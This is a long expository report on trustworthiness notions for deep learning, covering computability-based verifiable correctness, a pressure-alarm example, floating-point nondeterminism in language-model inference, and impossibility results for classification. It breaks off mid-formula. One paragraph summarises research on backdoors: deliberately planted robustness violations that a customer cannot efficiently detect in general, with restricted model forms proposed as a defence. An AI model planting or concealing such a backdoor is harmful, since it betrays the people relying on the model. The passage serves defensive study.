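# Verifiable correctness and practical reliability as notions of trustworthiness for deep learning

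## The question, and what any guarantee has to specify

A system is trustworthy if it has properties that justify people in relying on it. Researchers disagree about which properties those are for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses large neural networks. The strictest view is that a network is trustworthy only if someone can guarantee that its answers are correct on every input. Weaker views require only that the network abstains when its answer is uncertain, has a particular property that has been proved, or rarely fails.

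In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), a group in Munich, work out the strict view mathematically and apply it to the European Union's regulation of AI systems. Their criterion, verifiable correctness, roughly requires that a digital computer be able to produce the right output for every admissible input, to within any error bound chosen in advance. They find that common tasks cannot meet it. They also call the criterion "rather strict", and grant that other notions of trustworthiness are more practical and that the choice among them matters a good deal.

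Some researchers would choose the strict end. *Continuously Ordered Hierarchies of Algorithmic Information in Digital Twinning and Signal Processing* (2025), a paper on computer models that mirror physical systems, concludes that computable analysis, the mathematics behind the strict criterion, is the correct framework for any technology that needs provable guarantees. It also acknowledges that comprehensive tools for computable analysis have yet to reach engineering practice.

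The introduction to the AI Act paper describes three demands that one might make of a deep learning system. The ideal is that it delivers verifiably correct results. A less ambitious demand is that it detects when it cannot solve a task or handle an input correctly, then stops and asks a human for help. The third is that it discloses the factors behind a decision and how they interact, so that people can judge the system before or after the decision. Boche and colleagues report that these demands are equivalent on digital hardware under certain circumstances. This is surprising, because a system that always stops and asks for help never gives a wrong answer but is useless, and a system can disclose every factor behind a wrong answer. The result depends on how one translates the demands into the theory of computation.

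### Networks, training and ground truth

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. Its building block is the artificial neuron, which Kutyniok, in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, writes as

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \rho\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j w_j - b\Big).$$

A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products, subtracts a number $b$ called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function $\rho$. The usual choice of $\rho$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5, and bias 0.1, the sum is 2 − 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the neuron outputs 0.4. If the second input is 5 instead, the sum is −0.6 and the output is 0. A network arranges these neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

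To train a neural network, a developer collects pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each consisting of an input and its desired output, and holds some back as test data. The developer then fixes the number of layers and neurons and runs an optimisation procedure, usually a variant of gradient descent, that changes the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss function. A popular loss is the mean squared error, the average of $\|\Phi(x_i) - y_i\|^2$ over the training pairs, where $\Phi$ is the network. After training, the developer checks the network on the test data.

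Errors can enter at several points. Perhaps no network of the chosen size comes close to the desired function. If one does, training may fail to find it. And a network that fits its training data well may still do badly on new inputs. Kutyniok treats these as separate components of the total error, each with its own line of research.

The "desired function" is the ground truth, the function that gives the correct output for every input of the task. Training data reveal it at finitely many points, and often only approximately. How much else is known about it varies widely by task. In an inverse problem, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements, the physics that produced the measurements is known and effectively defines the right answer. But nobody can write down a comparable formula that determines from its pixels whether a street photograph shows a pedestrian. *Neural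 Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the lack of such a formula as the normal case, reporting a long-standing consensus that people turn to machine learning when they have example inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. Some tasks may not have a ground truth at all. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, acknowledge that some decisions rest on such incomplete information that no clear assignment of right and wrong is possible, and that their formalism would have trouble with them.

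Even where a ground truth exists, it can be described in more than one way. A digital image, for example, can be described as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 256 or as a grid of arbitrary real numbers in that range. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that this choice decisively affects which guarantees are feasible.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, against which the system can be checked. A complete ground truth is the most demanding specification, and most specifications require far less. For ordinary programs, they are often easy to identify, such as that the program must finish or that its processes must not wait for each other forever. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that for neural networks, by contrast, it may be unclear what correctness means until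 someone formalises it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned models, adds that a specification of the intended function can be impractical or impossible to write. Researchers have mostly worked on narrower properties, above all local robustness, which requires that a network's classification stay the same within a stated distance of a given input.

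### An umbrella term

"Trustworthiness" covers much more than correctness. Boche and colleagues call it "an umbrella term" for privacy, security, resilience, reliability and accountability, and note that it has no universally accepted formal definition.

*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It lists fifteen characteristics that may contribute to trustworthiness, from accountability to usability, and which of them count depends on the product and the context. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision at the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, names seven characteristics. It treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other six. It also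 warns that the characteristics can conflict, and describes trustworthiness as a social concept that ranges across a spectrum. Proving a theorem about either definition would require first replacing it with something narrower.

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked in 2019 that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and the AI Act turned this into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read those requirements as defining "correct functioning", which regulators use as a proxy for trustworthiness. A system functions correctly in this sense when it meets requirements set in advance, including ones on documentation and human oversight, so it can function correctly and still give some wrong answers.

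Academic authors don't agree on what trustworthiness means either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They found "a contested terrain" on which technical, psychological, ethical and societal ideas compete, and they found no explicit method of verification or validation in 34 of the papers. In the wider literature, some authors use the word for an attribute of the system and others for a user's impression of it, but only an attribute of the system could be proved.

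People who build and buy systems seem to agree more on what trustworthiness means. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), respondents from telecoms, defence, banking, aviation and other fields converged on the working definition that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. The study finds this definition in tension with generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic by design. The definition is close to saying that a system must conform to its specification, but someone still has to specify what the system is supposed to do.

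The dispute between strict and practical notions concerns this narrower question of correct behaviour. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok say that their computability concepts mainly secure what they call a system's integrity, meaning that it stays within its specified margin of operation. A network could have integrity and still leak its users' data.

### Four questions for any guarantee

A vendor's promise that a network is "correct" means nothing until the vendor specifies the standard for correctness, the inputs covered, the degree of certainty, and who can check the claim.

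A network may be correct relative to the ground truth, a weaker specification, or only the labels in a test set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual formal statement of network verification, which has one condition on inputs and another that describes unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier must determine whether any input that satisfies the first condition leads to an unsafe output. If none does, the network is correct relative to that pair of conditions, although it may still give many wrong answers that the second condition doesn't cover.

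A guarantee may cover all admissible *inputs*, those in a region around one example, those a particular source tends to produce, or only the input the system is currently handling. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) traces a similar distinction to Alan Turing, who separated judging how accurate a finished answer is from predicting how accurate a method will be. A method with no general guarantee may still produce an answer that someone can confirm. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, even without knowing how to find them.

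*Certainty* can rest on anything from a mathematical proof down to a good track record. In testing, the developer runs the system on particular inputs and looks for errors. Model checking verifies a model of the system against its formal specification, which takes more computation. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok caution that, in general, finding no errors with even the most expressive automated methods does not guarantee correctness and only raises confidence in the system. This is too pessimistic for some networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* states that the verification problem can be solved exactly if the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, as they are with the activation function described above and suitable conditions.

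A proof of that kind still has assumptions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* mentions reported discrepancies between the real numbers used in verification and the rounded, floating-point numbers used in training, so the verified network may differ slightly from the one that runs. A good record doesn't guarantee the outcome in any single case. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok consider it conceivable that self-driving cars will prevail simply because they improve the accident statistics. Such statistics would be a strong reason to use the cars, but any particular journey could still end in an accident.

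*Who can check* the guarantee is the easiest of the four to forget. A company may train a network for a customer who has no reason to trust it. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) discusses earlier work on "backdoors", which are deliberately planted violations of robustness. In the most general case, nobody can efficiently tell a robust model from a backdoored one, even with a full description of the model. The paper proposes restricting the form of the model. The customer first checks that the delivered model has the prescribed form and rejects it if not. For models of that form, a sound test of robustness exists under certain complexity assumptions. The customer can then check robustness without trusting the trainer, but the restriction limits which functions the model can express.

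This question is easy to miss when a guarantee is called "verifiable". For ISO and IEC, verifiability includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence, so a carefully measured failure rate could qualify. In the Munich papers, the guarantee comes from the design of the algorithm. Anyone who accepts the proof that the algorithm works can rely on each output, within the stated error bound, but a user who has only the output cannot check the guarantee.

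### The alarm

An example small enough to analyse completely will help to keep the notions apart. A plant needs an alarm that depends on a single quantity $x$ between −1 and 1, say the pressure in a tank relative to a limit, rescaled so that 0 is the limit itself. The alarm must sound exactly when $x$ is at least 0. Its ground truth is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (sound)} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ 0 \text{ (stay silent)} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

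The program that controls the alarm never receives $x$ itself. It can request approximations as often as it likes and to any precision. For each request, it chooses a whole number $k$ and gets back a fraction that differs from $x$ by at most $2^{-k}$. If $x$ is 0.3 and $k = 3$, the permitted error is 1/8, so 1/4 and 2/5 are both valid replies. With $k = 10$, the permitted error is below a thousandth. This is how the Munich group models real-number inputs to a digital computer. The model gives the program better access to $x$ than a physical sensor would, since a sensor guarantees only some bounded accuracy, which further requests can't improve.

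The alarm is a two-class classification problem, like deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. Its ground truth, unlike that of the tumour task, can be stated in one line without training data. If a guarantee turns out to be unattainable here, the cause is not vague requirements or poor data.

An engineer could promise that this alarm gives the right signal for every $x$ in the interval, that it gives the right signal unless a warning lamp is lit, or that it gives a wrong signal at most once in a stated number of readings from this plant. This report applies each notion of trustworthiness to the alarm in turn, starting with the strictest.

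## Correctness guaranteed by computability

An engineer who promises that the alarm gives the right signal at every pressure is promising verifiable correctness. Stating this promise exactly takes some mathematics because the pressure is a real number, which can have infinitely many digits, and a digital computer can handle only finitely many at a time.

### Real numbers on a digital computer

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the current symbol and the machine's internal state. The tape is unlimited, and a computation may take any finite number of steps. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, these machines can compute anything that a digital computer can. If no Turing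 machine can do a task, faster processors and larger memories won't help.

The tape can hold whole numbers and fractions exactly, but not the square root of 2, so a program has to represent it. Given any whole number $k$, the program returns a fraction $r_k$ that differs from $\sqrt{2}$ by at most $2^{-k}$. For example, it can find the largest whole number $m$ with $m^2 \le 2 \cdot 4^k$ and return $m/2^k$. Then $\sqrt{2}$ lies between $m/2^k$ and $(m+1)/2^k$, which are exactly $2^{-k}$ apart, so the error is at most $2^{-k}$.

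| $k$ | $m$ | $r_k = m/2^k$ | actual error | permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 45 | 1.40625 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1448 | 1.4140625 | 0.00015 | 0.00098 |

A sequence of fractions like this, which a program produces with a known error at each step, is a representation of the number. Each number has many representations. If the program returned $(m+1)/2^k$ instead, the sequence would still represent $\sqrt{2}$, but its entry for $k = 3$ would be 1.5.

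Some real numbers have no representation. One can list all possible programs, but no list contains all real numbers, so there are numbers that no program approximates. Boche and colleagues allow only numbers with a representation as inputs. They mention that the theory can be extended to the others under certain conditions, and treat the difference as negligible for their purposes.

### One program for every input

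A function $f$ is *Borel-Turing computable*, or computable for short, if a single Turing machine turns every representation of every admissible input $x$ into a representation of $f(x)$. The user chooses an error bound. The machine computes how precise an approximation of $x$ this bound requires, reads an approximation of that precision, and returns a rational number within the bound of $f(x)$.

The problem is difficult because a single program must give the right signal for every pressure. For any one pressure, a trivial program is enough, either one that always sounds the alarm or one that always stays silent.

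The activation function from the previous section, $\rho(x) = \max\{0, x\}$, is a simple example of a computable function. To find $\rho(x)$ to within $2^{-k}$, a program requests an approximation $q$ of $x$ to within $2^{-k}$ and returns $q$, or 0 if $q$ is negative. This works because $\rho$ never increases an error. For example, if $x = 0.0001$, $k = 10$ and $q = -0.0005$, the program returns 0. Although $q$ has the wrong sign, the result is off by only 0.0001, well within the permitted error of $2^{-10} \approx 0.001$.

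### Why computable functions are continuous

If the alarm's program misjudges the sign, its output is wrong, because the ground truth jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. This jump makes the ground truth uncomputable, since every computable function is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the output.

A computable function is continuous because the program computing it must answer after finitely many requests. Suppose that on input $x$ the program returns an answer within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, that its most precise request was for $x$ to within $2^{-K}$, and that every reply was twice as accurate as necessary, which the rules allow. Each reply is then also permitted for any other input $x'$ within $2^{-(K+1)}$ of $x$. The program may therefore receive the same replies on $x'$, in which case it returns the same answer. That answer must also be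 within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x')$, so $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon$, $f$ is continuous at $x$.

Suppose the pressure is exactly at the limit, and the alarm program receives the reply 0 to every request up to $k = 20$ and then sounds the alarm. If the pressure were instead $2^{-20}$ (about a millionth) below the limit, 0 would still be a permitted reply to all of those requests. Given the same replies, the program would wrongly sound the alarm. A program that makes more requests before sounding the alarm can fail in the same way at a pressure closer to the limit. So the alarm's ground truth is not computable, and the same is true of many other classification tasks for the same reason.

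Continuity is necessary but not sufficient for computability. A constant function is continuous, but no program can compute it if its value is a real number that has no representation.

The alarm fails because the error must be known. If the program only had to settle on the right signal eventually, it could request an approximation $q_k$ at step $k$ and sound the alarm unless $q_k$ is below $-2^{-k}$. If the pressure is at or above the limit, $q_k$ is never that low, and the alarm keeps sounding. If the pressure is a billionth below the limit, the alarm stays silent from the 31st request at the latest. This program settles on the right signal for every pressure, but the plant's operators can't tell when it has settled, so an alarm that is still sounding may be right or may later stop. The definition of a computable function requires a known error on every input because otherwise nobody could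 rely on any particular answer.

Boche and colleagues remark that if a function is not computable, every algorithm fails to converge to the right value on some input. The revising alarm is a counterexample unless "converge" means converging with a known bound on the error.

The alarm is not computable even under *Banach-Mazur computability*, the weakest common definition, which Boche and colleagues also use in their work on classification. A sequence of real numbers is computable if one program, given $n$ and $k$, approximates the $n$-th number to within $2^{-k}$. A function is Banach-Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. Every Borel-Turing computable function has this property, but the property doesn't require a single machine that converts representations of inputs into representations of outputs. Banach-Mazur computable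 functions are still continuous on the computable numbers, which rules out the alarm. A function that is not Banach-Mazur computable is not computable in any usual sense, so this definition is useful for stating impossibility results.

### Transparent implementations

Boche and colleagues connect computability to trust through the transparency of implementations. An implementation on a Turing machine is *transparent* if any two representations of the same input lead to the same outcome.

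A simple alarm program shows how this can go wrong. It makes a single request, with $k = 10$, and sounds the alarm if the reply is at least 0. If the pressure is −0.0005, then 0 and −0.001 are both permitted replies. The program sounds the alarm on the first and stays silent on the second, although the pressure is the same. The Munich group considers such an implementation opaque because its decision depends on how the machine writes down a number, which is not an input of $f$, although the inputs are supposed to include every factor that determines the outcome.

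They prove that an algorithm with a transparent implementation that realises $f$ exists on a Turing machine if and only if $f$ is computable. An algorithm realises $f$ if it outputs $f(x)$ for every input $x$.

- Suppose $f$ is computable. Then some machine turns every representation of $x$ into a representation of $f(x)$. Any two representations of $x$ therefore lead to the same number, so the implementation is transparent, and it realises $f$.
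- Suppose an algorithm with a transparent implementation realises $f$. Then its machine turns every representation of $x$ into a representation of $f(x)$, and this is the definition of a computable function.

The group also proves that a non-transparent implementation cannot realise $f$, because if two representations of some $x$ lead to different outcomes, at most one can be $f(x)$.

The proofs are short because the results follow mostly from the definitions. The lemma makes the word "transparent" redundant in the theorem, since any algorithm that realises $f$ already has a transparent implementation. But a transparent program does not necessarily realise $f$. For example, a program that ignores its input and always sounds the alarm is transparent, but it is wrong at every pressure below the limit.

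This kind of transparency also differs greatly from the everyday kind. The group starts from the principle, taken from discussions of regulation, that the factors behind an algorithm's decision should be visible to legislators, operators, users and anyone else the decision affects. They describe a transparent implementation as a minimum requirement for this, but acknowledge that a deep network can meet the requirement and remain a black box. A network with billions of weights would satisfy the technical definition if a machine evaluated it with proper error control, even if nobody could explain its decisions.

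It is less clear that the technical property is even a minimum requirement. The one-request alarm lacks it, but the program is two lines long, and any operator can read it and see that it is unreliable within a thousandth of the limit. The operator can also see every factor behind its decision, including the rounding. The operator has no guarantee that the signal is right, but this is a problem of correctness rather than visibility.

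### Trained networks compute the wrong function perfectly

A trained network easily passes the test of computability. Take the neuron from the previous section, with weights 1 and −0.5 and bias 0.1. If each input is off by at most $\delta$, the weighted sum is off by at most $1.5\delta$, and the activation function doesn't enlarge this error. A program can therefore compute the output to within $2^{-k}$ by requesting both inputs to within $2^{-(k+1)}$. The same error calculation works for a whole network, layer by layer.

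Boche and colleagues state that a network is computable if its activation function is computable and its weights are computable numbers, because a network is a composition of simple functions. The standard activation functions are computable, and Boche and colleagues point out that any weights a training algorithm produces are computable numbers. The result extends to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and to any other design built from computable parts.

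So a digital computer can, in principle, evaluate a trained network to any precision with a guaranteed error. The strict notion of trustworthiness asks for more than this, because the network's output must agree with the ground truth and not merely with the network's own formula. A network with two neurons makes the difference plain:

$$\Phi(x) = \rho(1000x + 1) - \rho(1000x).$$

The network outputs 1 for every $x$ at or above 0 and 0 for every $x$ at or below −0.001, and its output rises linearly in between. At $x = -0.0005$ it outputs 0.5, which a machine could confirm to a million digits, but the correct output is 0. Increasing the weight from 1000 to a million would make the interval where the output is wrong a thousand times shorter, but no finite weight removes it.

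A plant can't act on an output of 0.5, so a final step has to turn the number into a signal, for instance by sounding the alarm when the output is at least 0.5. This step is discontinuous at the threshold, so it is not computable there. Most classifiers have such a step, since they compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. The guarantee covers the scores but not the choice between equal scores.

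### What the notion leaves out

Boche and colleagues deliberately ignore computing time, memory and energy. A function can be computable even if every program for it would take longer than the age of the universe to run on inputs of practical size. A proof that a function is not computable is therefore informative about real computers, but an engineer may have little use for a proof that it is computable.

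The notion also takes the function $f$ as given. If the plant's managers set the pressure limit too high, a verifiably correct alarm would always sound too late. Nobody can write $f$ down for a task like recognising pedestrians, so it may be impossible to show that a program computes it, even if some program does.

The definition describes a kind of computation that ordinary deep learning software doesn't perform. A machine in the theory can always obtain more digits, and it tracks its error. Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and discards the rest without recording the accumulated error.

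### When rounding changes the answer

Language models show what happens without that error control. A language model is a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The same prompt often produces different text even under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should produce the same text every time.

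Rounding can make the result of a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a popular 16-bit number format whose values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

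A language model adds up thousands of products at every step, and the hardware splits this work into parts that run at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that parallel hardware alone doesn't explain why outputs vary for the same input, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. The post's main explanation is that providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with demand. This explanation, which the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog, covers other kinds of processor as well as graphics processors (GPUs). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that batch size matters because it affects how the software divides each sum into blocks.

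Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models under twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the answers to more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark diverged at some point in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. With only 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points, so the 9.15-point figure is less dramatic than it looks. On the larger benchmark, the standard deviation was about one point.

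A rounding error can change the generated text when the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one example from the study, two runs had produced the same text up to a certain point. One run then chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". The other chose "have", at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Each run then continued from its own text, and after such a split the outputs can become very different.

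Ordinary changes in demand are enough to cause this. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With standard software, the load affected the text of the response on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer on 33 and 16 respectively. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for the first model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the second. Someone who cares only about the failure rate can therefore ignore the effect, even though the answers to some problems depended on how busy the server was.

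Comparing the texts from repeated runs understates how often the runs differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) instead compares the probabilities of individual tokens, which can reveal variation before any token changes. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) compares the numerical error inside models on two NVIDIA chips and one AMD chip, and finds that the size of the error for a given number format does not depend on the hardware.

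Outputs can also differ for reasons other than rounding. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared GPUs and noticed that one model's prompt template inserted the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6% of the outputs differ between GPUs. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

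### Making outputs repeatable

One remedy is to use more digits. FP32 works well, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Flipped tokens become rarer but are still possible. When Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast's method on seven matrix multiplications, none gave identical bits on all three types of GPU, though the differences were usually too small to change a token.

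The other remedy is to fix the order of addition. In Xin and colleagues' formal definition of the goal, the output may depend on the prompt, the random seed, the model, the hardware and software, and some settings chosen in advance, but not on the batch. *CoRun* (2026) stresses that this *batch invariance* is stronger than getting the same result twice from the same batch, since the other requests in the batch may change. Batch invariance resembles the Munich group's transparency because both definitions exclude influences from outside the problem.

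Batch invariance can slow inference considerably. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut its throughput by 56%. Newer methods seem to add much less overhead. Detent fixes only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard software. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. These figures come from the methods' own developers, on different workloads.

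Getting identical results on different hardware is harder still. Cooper and colleagues determine the order of addition from the matrices' dimensions alone, and use only operations whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit. All seven of their test multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Their method covers the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, but not other parts, such as the attention mechanism.

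Repeatability is useful for audits because anyone with the same set-up can rerun a request and check the output. It is still weaker than the strict notion of correctness. A computer that always adds 0.0016, 1 and 0.0027 in that order will always get 1, although the true sum is 1.0043. Xin and colleagues state that their outputs match only within one deployment, model and choice of settings. When they changed the settings, the text could change too. Their deterministic modes were also about as accurate at mathematics as the standard ones.

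A program that met the strict standard would compute an error bound for every score and, whenever the top two scores were too close to separate, recompute them with more digits. If one score was truly the highest, the program would find it, and so would choose the same token on any hardware and in any batch. If the top two scores were exactly equal, it would keep recomputing them with more digits and never choose a token.

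## Problems for which guaranteed correctness is impossible

The program that never chooses between two equal scores and the alarm at its exact limit have the same difficulty, which is that no finite number of approximations can confirm that two real numbers are equal. This difficulty extends beyond artificial examples to every classification task in which an input can change gradually from one class to another, and to some standard methods of reconstructing images.

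### Why every alarm program fails

As the previous section showed, a program that sounds the alarm at $x = 0$ after finitely many requests can also sound it, wrongly, at a pressure just below the limit. A program that instead stays silent or never decides at $x = 0$ fails there, because the alarm should sound. Every program therefore fails either at 0 or at a pressure just below it.

Boche and colleagues call this a *Type 1 failure*, meaning that no algorithm solves the problem correctly on every input. The definition in their preprint requires every algorithm to give an incorrect solution to some instance of the problem. The journal version only requires that, for some instance, the algorithm is "not guaranteed" to give a correct solution. The alarm meets even the stronger preprint definition if the program always reaches a decision.

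Random numbers don't help much. Suppose a program tosses coins, and at $x = 0$, with every reply equal to 0, it sounds the alarm with probability $p$. As the pressure approaches the limit from below, more of the program's requests can receive the reply 0, so the probability of a false alarm approaches $p$. The program is therefore right with probability $p$ at the limit and with probability barely above $1 - p$ just below it, so it cannot guarantee a better than 1/2 chance of being right at every pressure.

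A perfect alarm would even solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether the machine will eventually stop. For any machine, let the pressure be $x = -2^{-q}$ if the machine stops after exactly $q$ steps, and $x = 0$ if it never stops. A program can find $x$ to within $2^{-k}$, for any $k$, by running the machine for $k$ steps and returning $-2^{-q}$ if it has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. A correct alarm attached to this program would sound exactly when the machine never stops, which no program can determine in general. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) uses the same technique to prove its results on image reconstruction.

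### Classification in general

A classification problem assigns each input in some domain to one of finitely many classes. According to Boche and colleagues, a program can do this correctly on every input if and only if each class is *semi-decidable*, meaning that some program stops on every input in the class and on no other input. One direction is easy to see. Given such a program for each class, a computer can run them all side by side on the same input, and the one that stops reveals the class. (The paper's formal definition leaves out the condition on other inputs, without which every class would qualify, but the informal explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

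If the domain is an interval, such as the pressures from −1 to 1, a program can classify every input correctly only if all inputs belong to the same class. Suppose a program classifies every input correctly and two inputs $a$ and $b$ belong to different classes. The program can determine the class of their midpoint, which differs from that of $a$ or that of $b$, so one half of the interval between them again has ends in different classes. Repeated halving closes in on a single number $c$ and provides a representation of $c$ on which the program can run. The program classifies $c$ after finitely many requests, so, as with the alarm, it must give the same answer for all inputs close enough to $c$. But the halving has produced inputs from different classes arbitrarily close to $c$, which is a contradiction.

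Boche and colleagues reach the same conclusion more quickly, from the fact that computable functions are continuous and the domain is connected. Their argument isn't quite enough, because they admit only inputs that have a representation, and these leave gaps. A classification that changes at a number without a representation is continuous at every admissible input, but the halving argument rules it out too.

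The result also applies to images if each pixel can take any real value in a range. One can gradually blend a photograph of a street with a pedestrian into a photograph of the same street without one. If the ground truth assigns every blend to a class, every program fails on at least one blend.

Adding a class for inputs that fit no existing class, such as damaged images or objects of an unknown kind, is a sensible precaution, but it can make a computable classification non-computable. Boche and colleagues give the example of two classes, the numbers between 0 and 1 and the numbers between 2 and 3. A program can separate them by checking whether the input is above or below 1.5. Adding a class for inputs that belong to neither means widening the domain to include everything in between. The new domain has no gap, so the new classification isn't computable.

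### Classes that touch

Boche and colleagues also claim, more generally, that no program can classify correctly if the distance between two classes is zero, that is, if members of the two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. This claim is false as stated, and they give no separate proof of it, presenting it as a summary of their remarks on continuity.

For a counterexample, let one class be the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other the numbers between 1 and 2, with 1 itself excluded from the domain. The distance between the classes is zero, yet the following program classifies every admissible input correctly. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ it requests an approximation $q$ of $x$ to within $2^{-k}$.

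- If $q < 1 - 2^{-k}$, it answers that $x$ is in the lower class.
- If $q > 1 + 2^{-k}$, it answers that $x$ is in the upper class.
- Otherwise it continues with the next $k$.

Any answer is right, because $x$ lies within $2^{-k}$ of $q$. The program also always answers eventually, because $x$ differs from 1 by some nonzero amount $d$, and the program stops at the latest when $2^{-k}$ is less than $d/2$. For $x = 1.001$, this happens at $k = 11$. The program relies on the fact that an algorithm can find out which of two numbers is larger if they are not equal, which Boche and colleagues themselves state in the paper on inverse problems.

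The claim becomes correct if we require the classes to meet at an input in the domain. If an input in the domain belongs to one class, and inputs in the domain from another class come arbitrarily close to it, then no program classifies correctly, for the same reason as with the alarm. The pressure 0 is such an input, since it belongs to the class "sound" and is a limit of pressures from the class "stay silent". In the counterexample, the classes could meet only at 1, which is not in the domain. The corrected condition is sufficient but not necessary, as shown by the classification that changes at a number without a representation.

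The correction barely affects the rest of the paper, because the main examples have domains without gaps, which the halving argument covers. But it means the impossibility can depend on a single input. If 0 were not an admissible pressure, the alarm's ground truth would be computable, although nobody could say in advance how long the program might take to decide.

### When a correct network exists but training cannot find it

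A correct network may exist even though training can't find it. Boche and colleagues say that a *Type 2 failure* occurs when, for every learning algorithm, there is a task for which the algorithm doesn't produce a guaranteed correct solver, no matter what data it receives. Every Type 1 failure is also a Type 2 failure, since training can't find a solver that doesn't exist, so the interesting cases are tasks that do have a correct solver.

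Their main theorem concerns the recovery of a network from examples of its own behaviour. Someone fixes the number of layers and neurons, chooses the weights of a network $\Phi$, and hands over $n$ pairs $(x_i, \Phi(x_i))$. A learning algorithm must find weights that produce the same function. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The activation function is computable, is not a straight line, and never enlarges differences by more than a fixed factor.
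- The network has at least two layers, at least three neurons in the first layer, and a single output.
- The inputs come from a bounded region that contains more than isolated points or thin slices.

According to the theorem, for every data set size $n$, every distance $\varepsilon$ and every computable learning algorithm, there is a network with computable weights that the algorithm fails to learn. Given any data set of size $n$, even the most informative one, the algorithm outputs weights that are more than $\varepsilon$ away from any weights that would give the right function.

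The idea behind the theorem is that a function can be almost zero everywhere and still require enormous weights. With the activation function $\rho(x) = \max\{0, x\}$, three neurons are enough to make a narrow spike:

$$s_k(x) = k^2\rho(x) - 2k^2\rho(x - k^{-3}) + k^2\rho(x - 2k^{-3}).$$

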